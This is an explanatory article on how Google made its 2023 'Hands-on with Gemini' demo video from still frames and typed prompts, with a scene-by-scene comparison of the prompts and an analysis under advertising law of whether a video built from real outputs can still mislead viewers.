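# Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video: how it was made and what it means for trust in AI capability claims

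## What the video showed and how its making came to light

"Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI" is a six-minute promotional video that Google released on 6 December 2023, the day it launched its Gemini family of AI models. On screen a person draws, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures on a table, while a synthetic voice comments and answers questions as though the AI were watching and listening. Google had actually given Gemini still images from the footage and typed text. The company confirmed this to journalists within a day or so, but never conceded that the video was misleading. People have since argued over whether a video made this way can mislead even if every answer in it came from the model.

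### Google a year after ChatGPT

Google had long counted as a leader in AI research, but in November 2022 OpenAI, a smaller company with backing from Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT and took the public's attention. Google's own chatbot, Bard, made a poor start. In February 2023 it gave inaccurate information in a promotional video, a company event disappointed, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $100 billion in market value, according to Fox Business' *Alphabet soars as Wall Street cheers arrival of AI model Gemini*. Google therefore already had one costly AI video behind it when it launched Gemini. (Its standing has changed a good deal since. By May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, a consensus was forming in Silicon Valley that Google had caught up and could win the AI race.)

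The launch also came about two weeks after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist who later got Google to explain how it made the video, thought Google had almost certainly timed the launch to take advantage of the turmoil.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced Gemini with Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *Introducing Gemini*, they described three sizes of model: Ultra, the largest, Pro, the middle one, and Nano, which runs on a phone. The headline results came from Ultra, which beat the best earlier scores on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. But the public could not use Ultra yet, as Google was still running safety checks on it and promised it for early 2024. Pro was available that day in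 Bard, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and developers would get access to it on 13 December. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, took Pro to be Google's answer to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Ultra to be the competitor to OpenAI's best.

One of Gemini's main selling points was that it is multimodal, meaning it takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. The text and images a user gives the model make up the prompt. Platformer reported that at a press briefing the day before the launch, a Google executive uploaded a photograph of a student's maths homework, and Gemini found the step where the working went wrong and explained how to correct it.

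Viewers could not try the same thing in Bard. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* describes an attempt to test Gemini there, but according to Bard's release notes, Gemini Pro was available for text prompts only, with other kinds of input to follow. For most people, then, the video was the closest they could get to seeing Gemini handle pictures.

### What viewers saw

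The video opens with on-screen text in which Google says it has been "capturing footage" to try Gemini out on many kinds of task, and that it gave the model a series of images to reason about. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* describes how the screen then splits, with the footage on the left and Gemini's seemingly live interpretation on the right. The soundtrack is a conversation between a person and a robotic voice.

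The best-known scene comes first. A hand draws a squiggle and turns it into a duck line by line while the voice comments on the drawing. The person colours the duck blue, which the voice calls unrealistic, and then produces a blue toy duck, and the voice exclaims "What the quack!" When the person asks whether the toy will float, the voice is unsure what it is made of until the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. In the quick scenes that follow, the voice tracks a ball of paper under shuffled cups, names the game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures, corrects the order of three sketches of the sun, Saturn and Earth, and recognises shadow puppets. It identifies a dot-to-dot picture as a crab before anyone has joined the dots. With a world map on the table, it appears to invent a game of guessing countries.

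The speed of Gemini's replies made the video much more impressive. Android Authority found Gemini so responsive that it "could have been a person", and TechCrunch admitted that the video had weakened its earlier doubt that Google could ship a serious competitor. Both were describing what looked like a live interaction, in which the model receives speech and video as they happen and answers at once. Google did add a note to the video's YouTube description, saying that it had reduced latency (the time between giving a model its input and getting its response) and shortened Gemini's outputs. Pixel Envy still took the video for a real session that had only been sped up.

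Pichai shared the video on X on 6 December, telling followers that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action". TechCrunch reported that it had a million views by the next day. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* later gave a YouTube count of 1.6 million, and BGR reported just over 1.66 million views and 44,000 likes a few days after the launch.

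### What Google had already published

On the day the video came out, Google's developer blog published *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which described "some of the prompting approaches" used in the video. Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, covered about ten activities, including the rock, paper, scissors gestures, the planets, the cups and the map game, and showed photographs next to the typed prompts and Gemini's typed replies. The post defines multimodal prompting as combining different kinds of input, "image and text in this case". For a game of charades, Chen described showing the model "a few still frames" from filmed footage. Chen also wrote that answers mixing text with newly generated images would not be ready in the first version people could try.

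A careful reader could have worked out from this that nobody had talked to Gemini. But Chen wrote the post as a starter guide for developers who wanted to try their own prompts, and never stated outright that the conversation in the video had not taken place live. The post also leaves out the drawing of the duck. Few viewers are likely to have reached the post, because the link was in the part of the video's description that a viewer has to click to open. SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video of its new Gemini* (2023) pointed out that someone who only watched the video could not necessarily have learned any of this.

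### Olson's column and Google's confirmation

When Olson asked Google about the video, a spokesperson replied that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", and pointed to a site showing how to prompt Gemini with photographs of hands, drawings and other objects. TechCrunch credited Olson on Thursday 7 December as the first to report the discrepancy, so the column was out by then.

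Google's blog already gave the prompts for many scenes, but Chen had documented only a selection of the activities. The spokesperson's statement in Olson's column covered the whole video, including the parts Chen had left out. Olson concluded from it that the demonstration had not run in real time or by voice, and that the human speaker on the soundtrack was reading out prompts that Google had given the model in writing. The blog post had left readers to infer this. Olson also objected that the video did not specify which Gemini model had produced the answers.

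According to a longer version of Google's explanation printed by TechCrunch, Google first filmed the footage, then prompted Gemini with still frames from it and with text. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that Google dubbed the voice in afterwards. The video is therefore a reconstructed demonstration, which Google assembled from separate inputs and outputs.

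Google also told the BBC that it had prompted Gemini with still frames and text. Its spokesperson added that the video "shows real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that Google had made it to show the range of the model's abilities and to inspire developers. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of Gemini's leaders, made much the same case on X on 7 December. On 11 December, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, called the video "completely real" on stage at a conference (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

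Some of the coverage overstated what Google had said. Young (2023), in *Google Found Faking It, Lambasted Over Gemini AI Demo Video*, wrote that the firm had admitted to faking the video. HotHardware's *Google Confirms Its Awesome Gemini AI Demo Was Staged And Explains Why* begins by saying that Google confirmed the video was "somewhat misleading", but reports a few lines later that Google did not think it had done anything wrong. The later statement fits the quotations. Google's spokespeople confirmed how the video was made, but one of them asked TechCrunch to remove "faked" from its headline.

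### How users, employees and investors reacted

The video stayed on the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, throughout Thursday. TheWrap's *Google’s Gemini Marketing Trick* quotes one user there who wrote "I was fooled" and complained that Google had also gamed the benchmarks. Grady Booch, a senior engineer and IBM Fellow, replied to Vinyals on X with a remark about "the age-old art of deceptive demos" and said Google should have made the method "abundantly clear". Rowan Cheung, a commentator on AI, found the rock, paper, scissors scene "particularly shocking" and asked whether this was a PR mistake or a sign that Google was further behind ChatGPT than people had thought. Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, thought Gemini looked like a great model but called the affair a "PR fail" because people were now writing about the video instead of the model.

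Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, showed that ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, could already do many of the things in the video. This bears on how new Gemini's abilities were rather than how Google filmed them, and Olson used it to argue that Google was still trying to catch up with OpenAI. Olson made exceptions for following the ball under the cup and guessing the crab, which Olson thought showed glimmers of reasoning that other AI models lacked.

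The coverage does not show any of these X users exposing how Google made the video before Olson did. Booch was replying to a post that Vinyals wrote after the story had broken. Cheung's remarks appear without a date in an article of 11 December. Mollick's tests predate Olson's column, which cites them, but as Olson describes them, they concerned what ChatGPT could do.

Google employees also raised concerns about the video internally and shared memes about the gap between it and the real model, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), which draws on reports by Bloomberg and The Information. One employee told Bloomberg that the video gave "an unrealistic picture" of how easy it is to get impressive answers from Gemini. This complaint is more precise than most outsiders' because it accepts that the answers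 were impressive and concerns the effort needed to get them. The employee was unnamed, and it is hard to tell how many colleagues agreed.

Eli Collins, vice president of product at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration, the video's most famous scene, was still at the research stage and not yet part of Google's products. "This is V1," he said, as quoted in The Decoder. His remark does not explain how Google obtained the running commentary on the drawing. TechCrunch's reporter had already doubted that the exchange happened as shown, because Chen's post left out the duck.

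Alphabet's shares rose after the launch, closing 5.3 per cent higher on Thursday 7 December and adding more than $80 billion to the company's value, Fox Business reported. The analysts it quoted discussed the range of model sizes and the prospect of a model that could beat GPT-4. Olson's column was out by the same day, so the rise doesn't reliably show what investors thought before the video was exposed. The shares traded lower on Friday. Streetbeat's *What's Going On With Google Parent Alphabet Stock Friday?* (2023), an entry in an investors' news feed, attributed the fall directly to the bad publicity about the video. It gave no figure for the fall and no evidence for the cause, so it is weak evidence that the episode cost Google anything on the stock market.

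### Which model was it?

Google called the model "Gemini" in the video and in Chen's post, without naming a size. The size mattered to anyone deciding what to expect from the product, since Pro was in Bard that day and Ultra was months from general release. Olson thought the demonstration was "(probably)" Ultra, TechCrunch called Ultra "more likely", and Gizmodo (2023) also wrote that Google had likely used it. None of the three cites a source, and they may all have reasoned that a company shows off its best model.

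With his post of 7 December, Vinyals published a recording of the developer tool answering combinations of images and text much like those in the video. The Decoder concluded from it that both Pro and Ultra had the underlying abilities. If that is right, Pro could have produced some of the scenes, but the recording doesn't show that it did. Different scenes may also have come from different models, so it remains unclear which model or models produced the video. From 13 December, developers could give Pro their own pictures and compare its answers with those in the video, while Ultra remained limited to the select customers, partners and safety experts to whom Google had promised early access.

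## What Gemini was given in each scene

The prompts Google published on its developer blog show how much help Gemini had in several of the scenes. Using hints, examples and instructions to get a model to perform a task is called elicitation. Developers do this routinely, and Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for people building on Gemini, describes prompt design as writing requests that "elicit accurate, high quality responses". A detailed prompt is legitimate, but it affects how much can be inferred from a correct answer, because a model that solves a puzzle after a hint may not be able to solve it without one.

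Few-shot prompting means giving a model worked examples of a task before asking it to handle a new case. People usually name these prompts by the number of examples, so a "five-shot" prompt has five and a "zero-shot" prompt has none, as Fireship's *The Gemini Lie* (2023), a YouTube commentary on the video, explains. In one prompt on the blog, Google showed Gemini some crochet ideas for blue and yellow yarn and then asked for ideas for blue and pink. The examples steer the answer without changing the model itself.

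### Four changes between the prompts and the film

Gemini received still frames where viewers see moving footage, and typed text where they hear speech. Some of the typed prompts were fuller than the questions the person asks aloud. Google also cut the waiting time before the answers. (TheWrap lists the shortened answers as a further embellishment.)

Typing the questions instead of speaking them made little difference, since the model receives the same words either way. Replacing video with still frames made a bigger difference because somebody has to choose the frames. A model watching a live feed has to detect when something relevant happens and work out which moments belong together. If the prompt consists of three photographs of hand gestures, the person who wrote it has already done that work. One reader commenting below Tom's Hardware's article thought both changes hardly mattered,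 because Google had only left out the steps of turning speech into text and clipping images from a video. To this reader, that seemed more like "streamlining for demo reliability" than a change in what the system could do.

The edited timing makes it hard to judge how close Gemini was to holding a conversation. Running images and text through a very large model took so much computing power in 2023 that interpreting video in real time was largely impractical, according to Assembly's *Google faces backlash for fabricating AI interactivity*, a reprint of a report by Benj Edwards. Google gave no response times in its note about latency or on its blog, so viewers could not tell how much delay it had cut.

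The fuller prompts could change the task itself, and how much they did so varies from scene to scene.

### The scenes beside the prompts

The right-hand column below comes from Google's post, except for the rubber duck entry, which comes from the BBC because the duck isn't in the post.

| Scene | In the video | Documented input |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand makes a series of gestures in silence | Pictures of all three gestures, with the text "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." |
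| Planets | "Is this the correct order?" | Nearly the same question, plus an instruction to consider the distance from the sun and explain the reasoning |
| Cars | "Based on their design, which of these would go faster?" | "Which of these cars is more aerodynamic?", plus a request to choose left or right and cite visual details |
| Rubber duck | The person squeezes the toy and remarks on the squeak | A still image of the duck, then text explaining that it squeaks when squeezed |
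| Map game | "Based on what you see, come up with a game idea" | The rules of the game and one worked round |

In the published version of the rock, paper, scissors scene, Google first showed Gemini the gestures one at a time. Gemini described the open hand correctly, mistook the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and read the two extended fingers as the number two. It named the game only when Google put all three pictures into one prompt and added a hint.

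TechCrunch concluded that Gemini "must be shown all three gestures at once". But Google had asked Gemini only to describe the single pictures, so its answers to them were not failures to recognise the game. A person would also struggle to recognise it from one fist on a table, and the video also shows a series of gestures before Gemini answers. The hint matters more because it narrows an open question about hand movements to a choice among games. Google did not publish an attempt without the hint, so it is unclear whether Gemini needed it. Fireship gave the same prompt, including the hint, to GPT-4, an older competitor, and it also named the game.

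For the planets, Google's extra instruction gave Gemini the rule for sorting. The sketches were in the order sun, Saturn, Earth, which is correct if they are sorted by size, largest first. Without the instruction, Gemini would have had to guess what kind of order was meant. TechCrunch wondered whether Gemini had first got the answer wrong, and whether it had even recognised the planets. Gemini probably told the sketches apart by itself, because its published answer names Earth and Saturn although the question mentions only the sun. Google did not say on the blog whether earlier attempts had failed.

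The published car prompt also removes a step by directing the model to aerodynamics, whereas the spoken question requires it to work out that a low, streamlined shape helps a car go faster. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) reports that Bard chose the wrong car when given the car question. But Bard used Gemini Pro only for text prompts at the time, so another system may have handled the picture, and the mistake is weak evidence about Gemini.

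In the rubber duck scene, the words gave Gemini about as much information as the video suggests, but as text instead of sound. According to the BBC, Google showed Gemini a still image of the duck and asked what it was made of, then described the squeak in text. Boing Boing's *Watch Google's Gemini AI show off its capabilities in mind-blowing demo* (2023), a near-transcript published before the story broke, quotes the voice as replying, "Oh, if it's squeaking, it's definitely going to float." A viewer would naturally think that Gemini had heard the toy. But the person also mentions the squeak aloud, so a model given only a transcript of the speech could have replied the same way.

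The gap between the video and the prompts on Google's blog is widest in the map game. Gemini seems to invent the game in the video, but Google proposed it in the prompt. Google told Gemini to think of a country and give a clue that fitted only that country, and explained that the player would answer by pointing at a map. It then gave Gemini an example round about Greenland, with a clue about a huge, icy island, a guess of Canada marked incorrect and a guess of Greenland marked correct.

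After that, Gemini wrote a clue about a country with kangaroos and koalas, and it judged from pictures that a finger on Brazil was wrong and a finger on Australia was right. Google pointed out that the hand in the example round was an illustration, so Gemini had applied the idea of pointing to a different kind of picture. But Google also wrote that it had "taught Gemini our game logic just by giving it an example", which is hard to reconcile with a scene in which the game seems to be Gemini's idea. The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game.

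Other prompts on the blog were short. For the charades, Google showed Gemini a few frames and typed "Guess what movie I'm acting out", and Gemini answered *The Matrix*. In a coin trick, Gemini first located the coin in the person's right hand, then detected from the next picture that it was gone. When Google asked how, Gemini answered that the person had palmed it. TechCrunch's description of the whole video as a series of "carefully tuned text prompts" therefore fits the cup game best and some other activities much less well.

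### The cup shuffle, step by step

Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* objected that Gemini appears in the video to recognise the game as soon as it sees the three cups, whereas Google had "trained" it to play. More precisely, Google gave Gemini two worked turns of the game as examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting.

The prompt numbered the positions 1 (left), 2 (middle) and 3 (right) and described each arrangement as a list of three words. At the start the ball was under the right-hand cup, so the list read "empty, empty, ball". If the ball is under one of the two cups being swapped, it moves to the other cup's position in the list. Otherwise it stays where it is.

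| Turn | Positions swapped | Where the ball is afterwards | Who worked it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | empty, empty, ball | Google |
| First example | 2 and 3 | empty, ball, empty | Google |
| Second example | 1 and 2 | ball, empty, empty | Google |
| Test | 1 and 3 | empty, empty, ball | Gemini |

For each of the two examples, Google supplied images of the swap, a label showing which cups had changed places and the resulting list. For the test, it supplied only images and the word "Swap:" with nothing after it. Gemini correctly recognised from the images that the outer two cups were changing places. The last line of the second example had put the ball in position 1, and Gemini correctly moved it to position 3.

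Google then asked for a summary of how the ball had got there, and Gemini recounted all three swaps correctly. Google presented this as a further success, but the prompt text already contained the first two swaps and their results, and Gemini had worked out only the third from pictures.

This task does require visual reasoning, but much less than the one in the film. To follow a live shuffle, a model would have to identify where each swap starts and ends in continuous movement, and track the ball without being told its position after each turn. In the published version, Google had already split the shuffle into turns and recorded the ball's position after each one except the last. Only three pairs of cups could have been swapped, so a single correct answer might also be partly luck.

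Google admitted on the blog that Gemini would not always get the challenge right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors. Suppose the ball is in position 1, as it was after the second example, and the person swaps the cups in positions 2 and 3. The list should stay at "ball, empty, empty". The ball moved in both of Google's examples and again in the test, so the prompt included no swap that left the ball in place. A model that identified every swap correctly but always predicted that the ball would move would pass the published test and fail when two empty cups were swapped. Google did not explain the errors or say how frequent they were, so this is only one possible cause.

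### Did Gemini ever receive the spoken questions?

9to5Google noticed that the blog's prompts are "all worded differently from the video". Windows Central wrote that the prompts in the video were not the ones Google had given to Gemini. That doesn't follow from the difference in wording, because the post covers only some of the prompting behind the video, and Google may have used other prompts that it never published.

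A Google spokesperson said that the person's voiceover consisted of "real excerpts from the actual prompts" that had produced the answers, Assembly reports. The planets question could be an excerpt from its published prompt, give or take a word, with the hint cut off, but the car question could not, because its published prompt contains nothing about going faster. If the spokesperson was right, Google must have asked Gemini at least one other question about the cars.

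The same reasoning weakens the BBC's conclusion about the map game. The spoken request for a game idea, which also asks for emojis, does not appear in the published map prompts. The clue for Australia also differs, since Boing Boing's account of the video includes the Great Barrier Reef and the blog's version does not. Boing Boing's transcription is loose in places, but a writer is unlikely to have added the reef by accident, so Google probably ran the game more than once. Gemini may have suggested the game in one session and played it by Google's rules in another. However, an excerpt can omit the surrounding text, so the full prompt might have asked for a game idea and then described a guessing game with a map. Google has published too little to show which explanation is right.

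In the rock, paper, scissors scene, the person says nothing before Gemini answers, so the spokesperson's statement doesn't help show what Gemini was given. If Google used a hint, viewers could not have known about it.

The drawing of the duck is even harder to assess, because Google published no prompt for it. Recognising a duck in a still picture was not new, and DailyAI reproduces a test by Mollick in which GPT-4 did so. The commentary that follows the drawing from a squiggle to a bird to a duck remains unexplained. Google may have sent Gemini one frame for each stage with a short question, or it may have given much more guidance. The missing prompt is a reason to withhold judgement on the scene, but it does not show that Google invented the replies.

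### Vinyals's clip

The recording that Vinyals posted on 7 December bears on the suspicion that Gemini could not have answered such short questions. According to TheWrap, some brief prompts in it worked exactly like the longer ones on the blog. According to a description of the clip that TechCrunch added to its article, Gemini was told before the planets question that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects in the picture. It then answered correctly without the hint about distance from the sun.

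This answers part of TechCrunch's objection. Gemini did not need the hint in the question itself, so the short question in the video could have produced the answer. But the earlier instructions still helped, because they revealed the subject and told Gemini to pay attention to the order. They did not say that the order was distance from the sun, so the help was somewhat weaker than on the blog.

Hidden instructions can be reasonable for a single activity, such as a planets quiz for children. App developers often give a model standing instructions that users never see, and the users then get good answers to short questions. But the person in the video moves from ducks to maps to cups to planets, apparently without preparing the model for any of them. Writing separate instructions for each activity would require someone to know in advance what the person was about to do.

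The clip also did not reproduce the live interaction shown in the video, since it involved no real-time video or speech, as The Decoder noted. Because Vinyals posted it a day after the video came out, it shows that short questions could work after some preparation but does not establish that Google made the video that way. Accounts of the clip single out only the planets question, so it is unclear whether similar instructions would have been enough for Gemini to suggest the map game or follow the cups.

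## Whether a video with real outputs can mislead

Nobody at Google set out a full defence of the video, but the company's statements add up to one. Vinyals wrote on X that "all the user prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that it showed what products built with Gemini "could look like", as Windows Central quotes him. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Google had made "a few edits" and had been "upfront and transparent" about them. Hsiao, who called the video "completely real", added that Google had mentioned the shortening in the video itself, Robison reports. Together with the statement Google gave the BBC, these amount to four claims:

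1. The prompts and outputs in the video were real.
2. Google disclosed that it had shortened them.
3. A linked blog post explained how Google had made the video.
4. Google made the video to inspire developers.

Google's critics mostly grant that the outputs were real, but deny that this made the video fair.

### Real outputs and good intentions

Even TechCrunch, which called the video fake, accepted that Gemini "really does appear to have generated the responses". It objected that the video misled viewers about the "speed, accuracy, and fundamental mode of interaction". An interview can mislead in the same way. If a broadcaster records an answer to a long, leading question and airs it after a short, neutral one, every word is real, but the audience will think the interviewee needed no help.

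Cutting a hint or a worked example from a video can mislead viewers, because they would think less of the answer if they knew the model had been given that help. Google could reply that everyone who makes a film cuts things out, and TechCrunch conceded part of this when it asked who would want to watch "housekeeping commands". Cutting such a command is harmless if it has no effect on the answer.

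Hsiao explained "completely real" by saying that all the prompts and responses were real. That claim is consistent with everything Google has confirmed about the individual lines, but it isn't true of the spoken conversation, which never took place.

The aim of inspiring developers is credible, since Chen wrote the blog post for them and Google gave them access to Gemini Pro a week later. But Pichai also shared the video, titled "Hands-on with Gemini", with the general public. Windows Central pointed out that people expect a hands-on video to show real use of a product, not what one "could look like". Even with a good aim, the video could have given developers a false impression. Anyone planning an app around live speech and video needed to know that Google had used neither.

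### What Google disclosed, and where

Google put its disclosures in several places. DailyAI quotes the opening text. Kelley Drye, a law firm that wrote about the video in 2024, describes the on-screen note about shortening and the layout of the YouTube description. Deseret News (2023) also quotes the line about latency.

| Place | Wording | What a viewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text of the video | "showing it a series of images, and asking it to reason" | Gemini received images |
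| On screen at the start | "Sequences shortened throughout" | Google had cut the sequences |
| YouTube description, below the "more" button | "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity" | The real answers were slower and longer |
| Next to the line on latency | A link to Chen's post | The pictures and typed prompts for some of the activities |

The opening text is the best evidence in Google's favor because it is literally accurate and appears before any of the scenes. A very attentive viewer might have concluded from it that Gemini saw only stills. But Google begins the same sentence by saying it was "capturing footage" to test the model, and moving footage then plays while Gemini seems to react to it. Film is itself a series of images, so viewers had little reason to think Google meant a few selected frames. DailyAI's writer admits being too excited to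 notice the disclaimers at the start.

Gemini processed video as a set of frames, so Google could reasonably argue that prompting it with still images was little different from showing it video. But for standard video benchmarks, Google gave Gemini 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, whereas someone preparing a demonstration can pick the frames that show a gesture most clearly.

Google did not mention, on screen or in the description, that it had typed the questions, that Gemini had heard nothing, or that some prompts contained help missing from the soundtrack. Readers could infer much of this from Chen's post, which was linked in the description, but Windows Central objected that a link is no substitute for an explanation in the video.

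The notes about shortening may have strengthened the false impression. TechCrunch's reporter first took them to mean that Google had cut "a hesitation here and an overlong answer there". When a company admits to small edits, people tend to assume that it made no large ones. This also explains why reviewers disagreed about how open Google had been. 9to5Google called it "rather up-front" about the shortened sequences, and Fireship thought it "totally transparent" about the editing but added that this was "not totally obvious". Google was open about the shortening, but viewers had to leave the video to learn about the typed prompts.

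### Net impression

An advertisement's net impression is what the whole advertisement leads a reasonable viewer to believe, regardless of its individual statements. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to police its members' claims, applies this standard. In *Apple Intelligence* (2025), a decision on Apple's advertising, NAD explains that it considers words and pictures together and holds advertisers responsible for every message they reasonably convey, even unintended ones. A disclosure must be close to the claim, easy to read and hard to miss, and it cannot contradict the main message.

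By this standard, Google's aim of inspiring developers is no defence, and a note below the "more" button counts for little. Applying the standard also requires establishing what viewers believed. NAD uses its own judgement when it has no reliable consumer research. For the Gemini video, the evidence is mostly what journalists and forum users wrote. They are not a representative sample, but technology reporters should be better than most people at spotting a staged demonstration, and several thought they were watching Gemini respond live.

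### The sandpaper case

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), which concerned three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. An announcer promised to prove the cream's power on "tough, dry sandpaper", and a razor then shaved the surface clean. The surface was really plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on television, and it had to soak for about 80 minutes before anyone could shave it.

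The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, objected to the false soaking time and the hidden plexiglass. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer contested the finding on soaking time. The Court therefore had to decide whether the plexiglass would be deceptive even if the cream worked as shown. It accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had verified this, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves.

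The Court assumed that the cream worked and that Colgate had tested it, but still ruled against the company because viewers were not seeing the test. Colgate had argued that buyers care only whether a product performs as advertised, but the Court compared the commercials to a false testimonial. Even if the product is good, the seller has falsely told people that they can rely on something other than the seller's word. Later in 1965, a US appeals court applied the ruling to advertisements for car glass in *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission*. The film's producer had used an open window instead of glass, and the court held the glass company responsible even though the company said it hadn't known.

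Google's defence resembles Colgate's. The real outputs support the claims that Gemini could answer questions about such pictures and that Google had tried this. But the video also gave the impression that viewers were watching the exchange happen, and Pichai encouraged that impression by recommending the video as a way to see Gemini's capabilities "in action". On the Court's reasoning, real outputs do not excuse such a false impression if it affects buying decisions.

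The cases differ in some ways that help Google. Colgate replaced the sandpaper, so its commercials showed nothing about how the cream worked on sandpaper, while Google did use Gemini and show its answers. Google could also borrow an example from Colgate's lawyers, in which a celebrity signs a testimonial and the seller copies it onto other paper so that it shows up on camera. The Court saw no conflict between that example and its ruling, because the signed testimonial exists. The Gemini video might similarly be a more watchable copy of a real exchange. This argument works for scenes in which Google barely changed the prompt, but not for those in which the soundtrack omits a hint, because a copied testimonial has to keep the original's words.

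Colgate was selling a can of shaving cream, but much of what Google showed was not yet for sale, so it is harder to identify a purchase that the video influenced. Developers were, however, choosing between Google's models and OpenAI's.

Justice Harlan's partial dissent offers Google a better argument. Harlan thought the test should be whether the picture on the screen is accurate, regardless of what happens in the studio. If the cream shaves sandpaper that quickly, people who try it at home will see what they saw on television, and the plexiglass does them no harm. But this argument requires the product to work as shown. In December 2023, no product Google offered the public could hold the conversation in the video. Gemini Pro handled only text in Bard, and even the developer tool in Vinyals's clip worked with typed text and pictures. To satisfy Harlan's test, Google would have to show that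 Gemini could have managed the live interaction, which its spokespeople never claimed.

### A sped-up robot and a concept film

A video of real outputs can still give a false impression. Suppose a company films a robot folding laundry and plays the film at four times normal speed, with the words "4× speed" on the screen throughout. Viewers can work out that a five-second fold really took twenty seconds, so the film does not mislead them about the pace. But if someone off camera is steering the robot, most viewers will wrongly believe that it is working by itself, even though the caption is accurate. Google's notes about shortening similarly correct the viewer's idea of how fast Gemini answered, but not the belief that it was watching and listening.

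Suppose a film shows actors talking to smart glasses that nobody has built, and the words "Concept film: this product does not exist" stay on the screen. None of the glasses' answers are real, but viewers don't come away with a false belief about what the company can do today. The Supreme Court drew a similar line with the example of a commercial that uses mashed potato in place of ice cream. Actors can eat the potato on camera because it isn't there to prove anything. The substitution becomes misleading if the advertiser invites viewers to judge the ice cream's texture by looking at the potato.

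Real outputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a video to be honest. TechCrunch thought nobody would have minded if Google had opened the video with "This is a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested". Vinyals's phrase "could look like" might have had much the same effect on screen, but he wrote it on X a day after the launch. Google would probably have had to change the title too, since such a label doesn't fit well with "Hands-on".

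### The National Advertising Division's inquiry

NAD examined the video as part of its routine monitoring and announced the outcome on 12 September 2024. According to BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, the inquiry concerned whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly (*Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). Google had posted the video on YouTube and on Gemini's landing page.

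Google agreed not to post the standalone video on other channels and to unlist it, so that it would no longer appear in search results. People could still watch it alongside the blog post that explained how Google had made it. NAD did not review the merits of the claims. It treats them as though it had recommended that Google drop them, but only to check compliance. Google said it was "pleased to accept" this resolution, which is not an admission that the video was misleading.

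According to Kelley Drye, NAD did not expect the video to mislead people who saw it together with the blog post. This gives some support to Google's claim that the post explained the method. But those people would see the explanation beside the video, whereas viewers at launch had to look for it.

NAD closed the case without deciding whether the concern behind its inquiry was justified, but some lawyers have since made the outcome sound like a ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025) lists the case as one in which a video "overstated actual abilities". Mon writes in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that NAD "suggested" the on-screen note about shortening was not enough. That may be a fair account of the concern.

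### Apple's Siri advertising

NAD did reach findings in its 2025 review of Apple's iPhone 16 advertising. Apple had put "Available Now" above descriptions of Apple Intelligence features, including a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. Many of the features were not available when the phone went on sale in September 2024. Apple released some of them between October 2024 and March 2025, but the new Siri functions were still missing when NAD closed the case in April 2025.

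Apple pointed to press releases, support pages and a footnote that led to small print at the bottom of the page about features arriving "in the coming months". The National Advertising Division found these disclosures neither conspicuous nor close enough to the claims, and thought they contradicted the headline. It accepted a later version of the page, on which Apple had written in bold under each new Siri function that it was still in development. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025).

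The findings concern when Apple's features would arrive, not how Apple filmed them. NAD had also asked whether Apple's video "More Personal Siri" accurately showed how Siri performed at the time, but Apple permanently withdrew the video, so NAD did not review that question. The decision therefore sets no precedent on demonstration videos, but it shows that NAD gives little weight to an explanation that customers have to look for.

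In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a consumer class action over its Siri advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs quoted NAD's findings in their amended complaint. They relied on a survey estimate that buyers paid 5.5 per cent more because of the Siri marketing. For roughly 37 million devices at an average of about $1,110, that came to about $2.26 billion, roughly nine times the settlement. By late November, with a month left to submit claims, lawyers expected claimants to receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

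Apple argued that customers no longer have a claim for damages once a company delivers the features it advertised, but the case settled before any court ruled on this. Google could make a similar argument if later versions of Gemini can do what the video showed. That argument would concern what customers lost and wouldn't change what viewers believed in December 2023.

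## What such a video is evidence for

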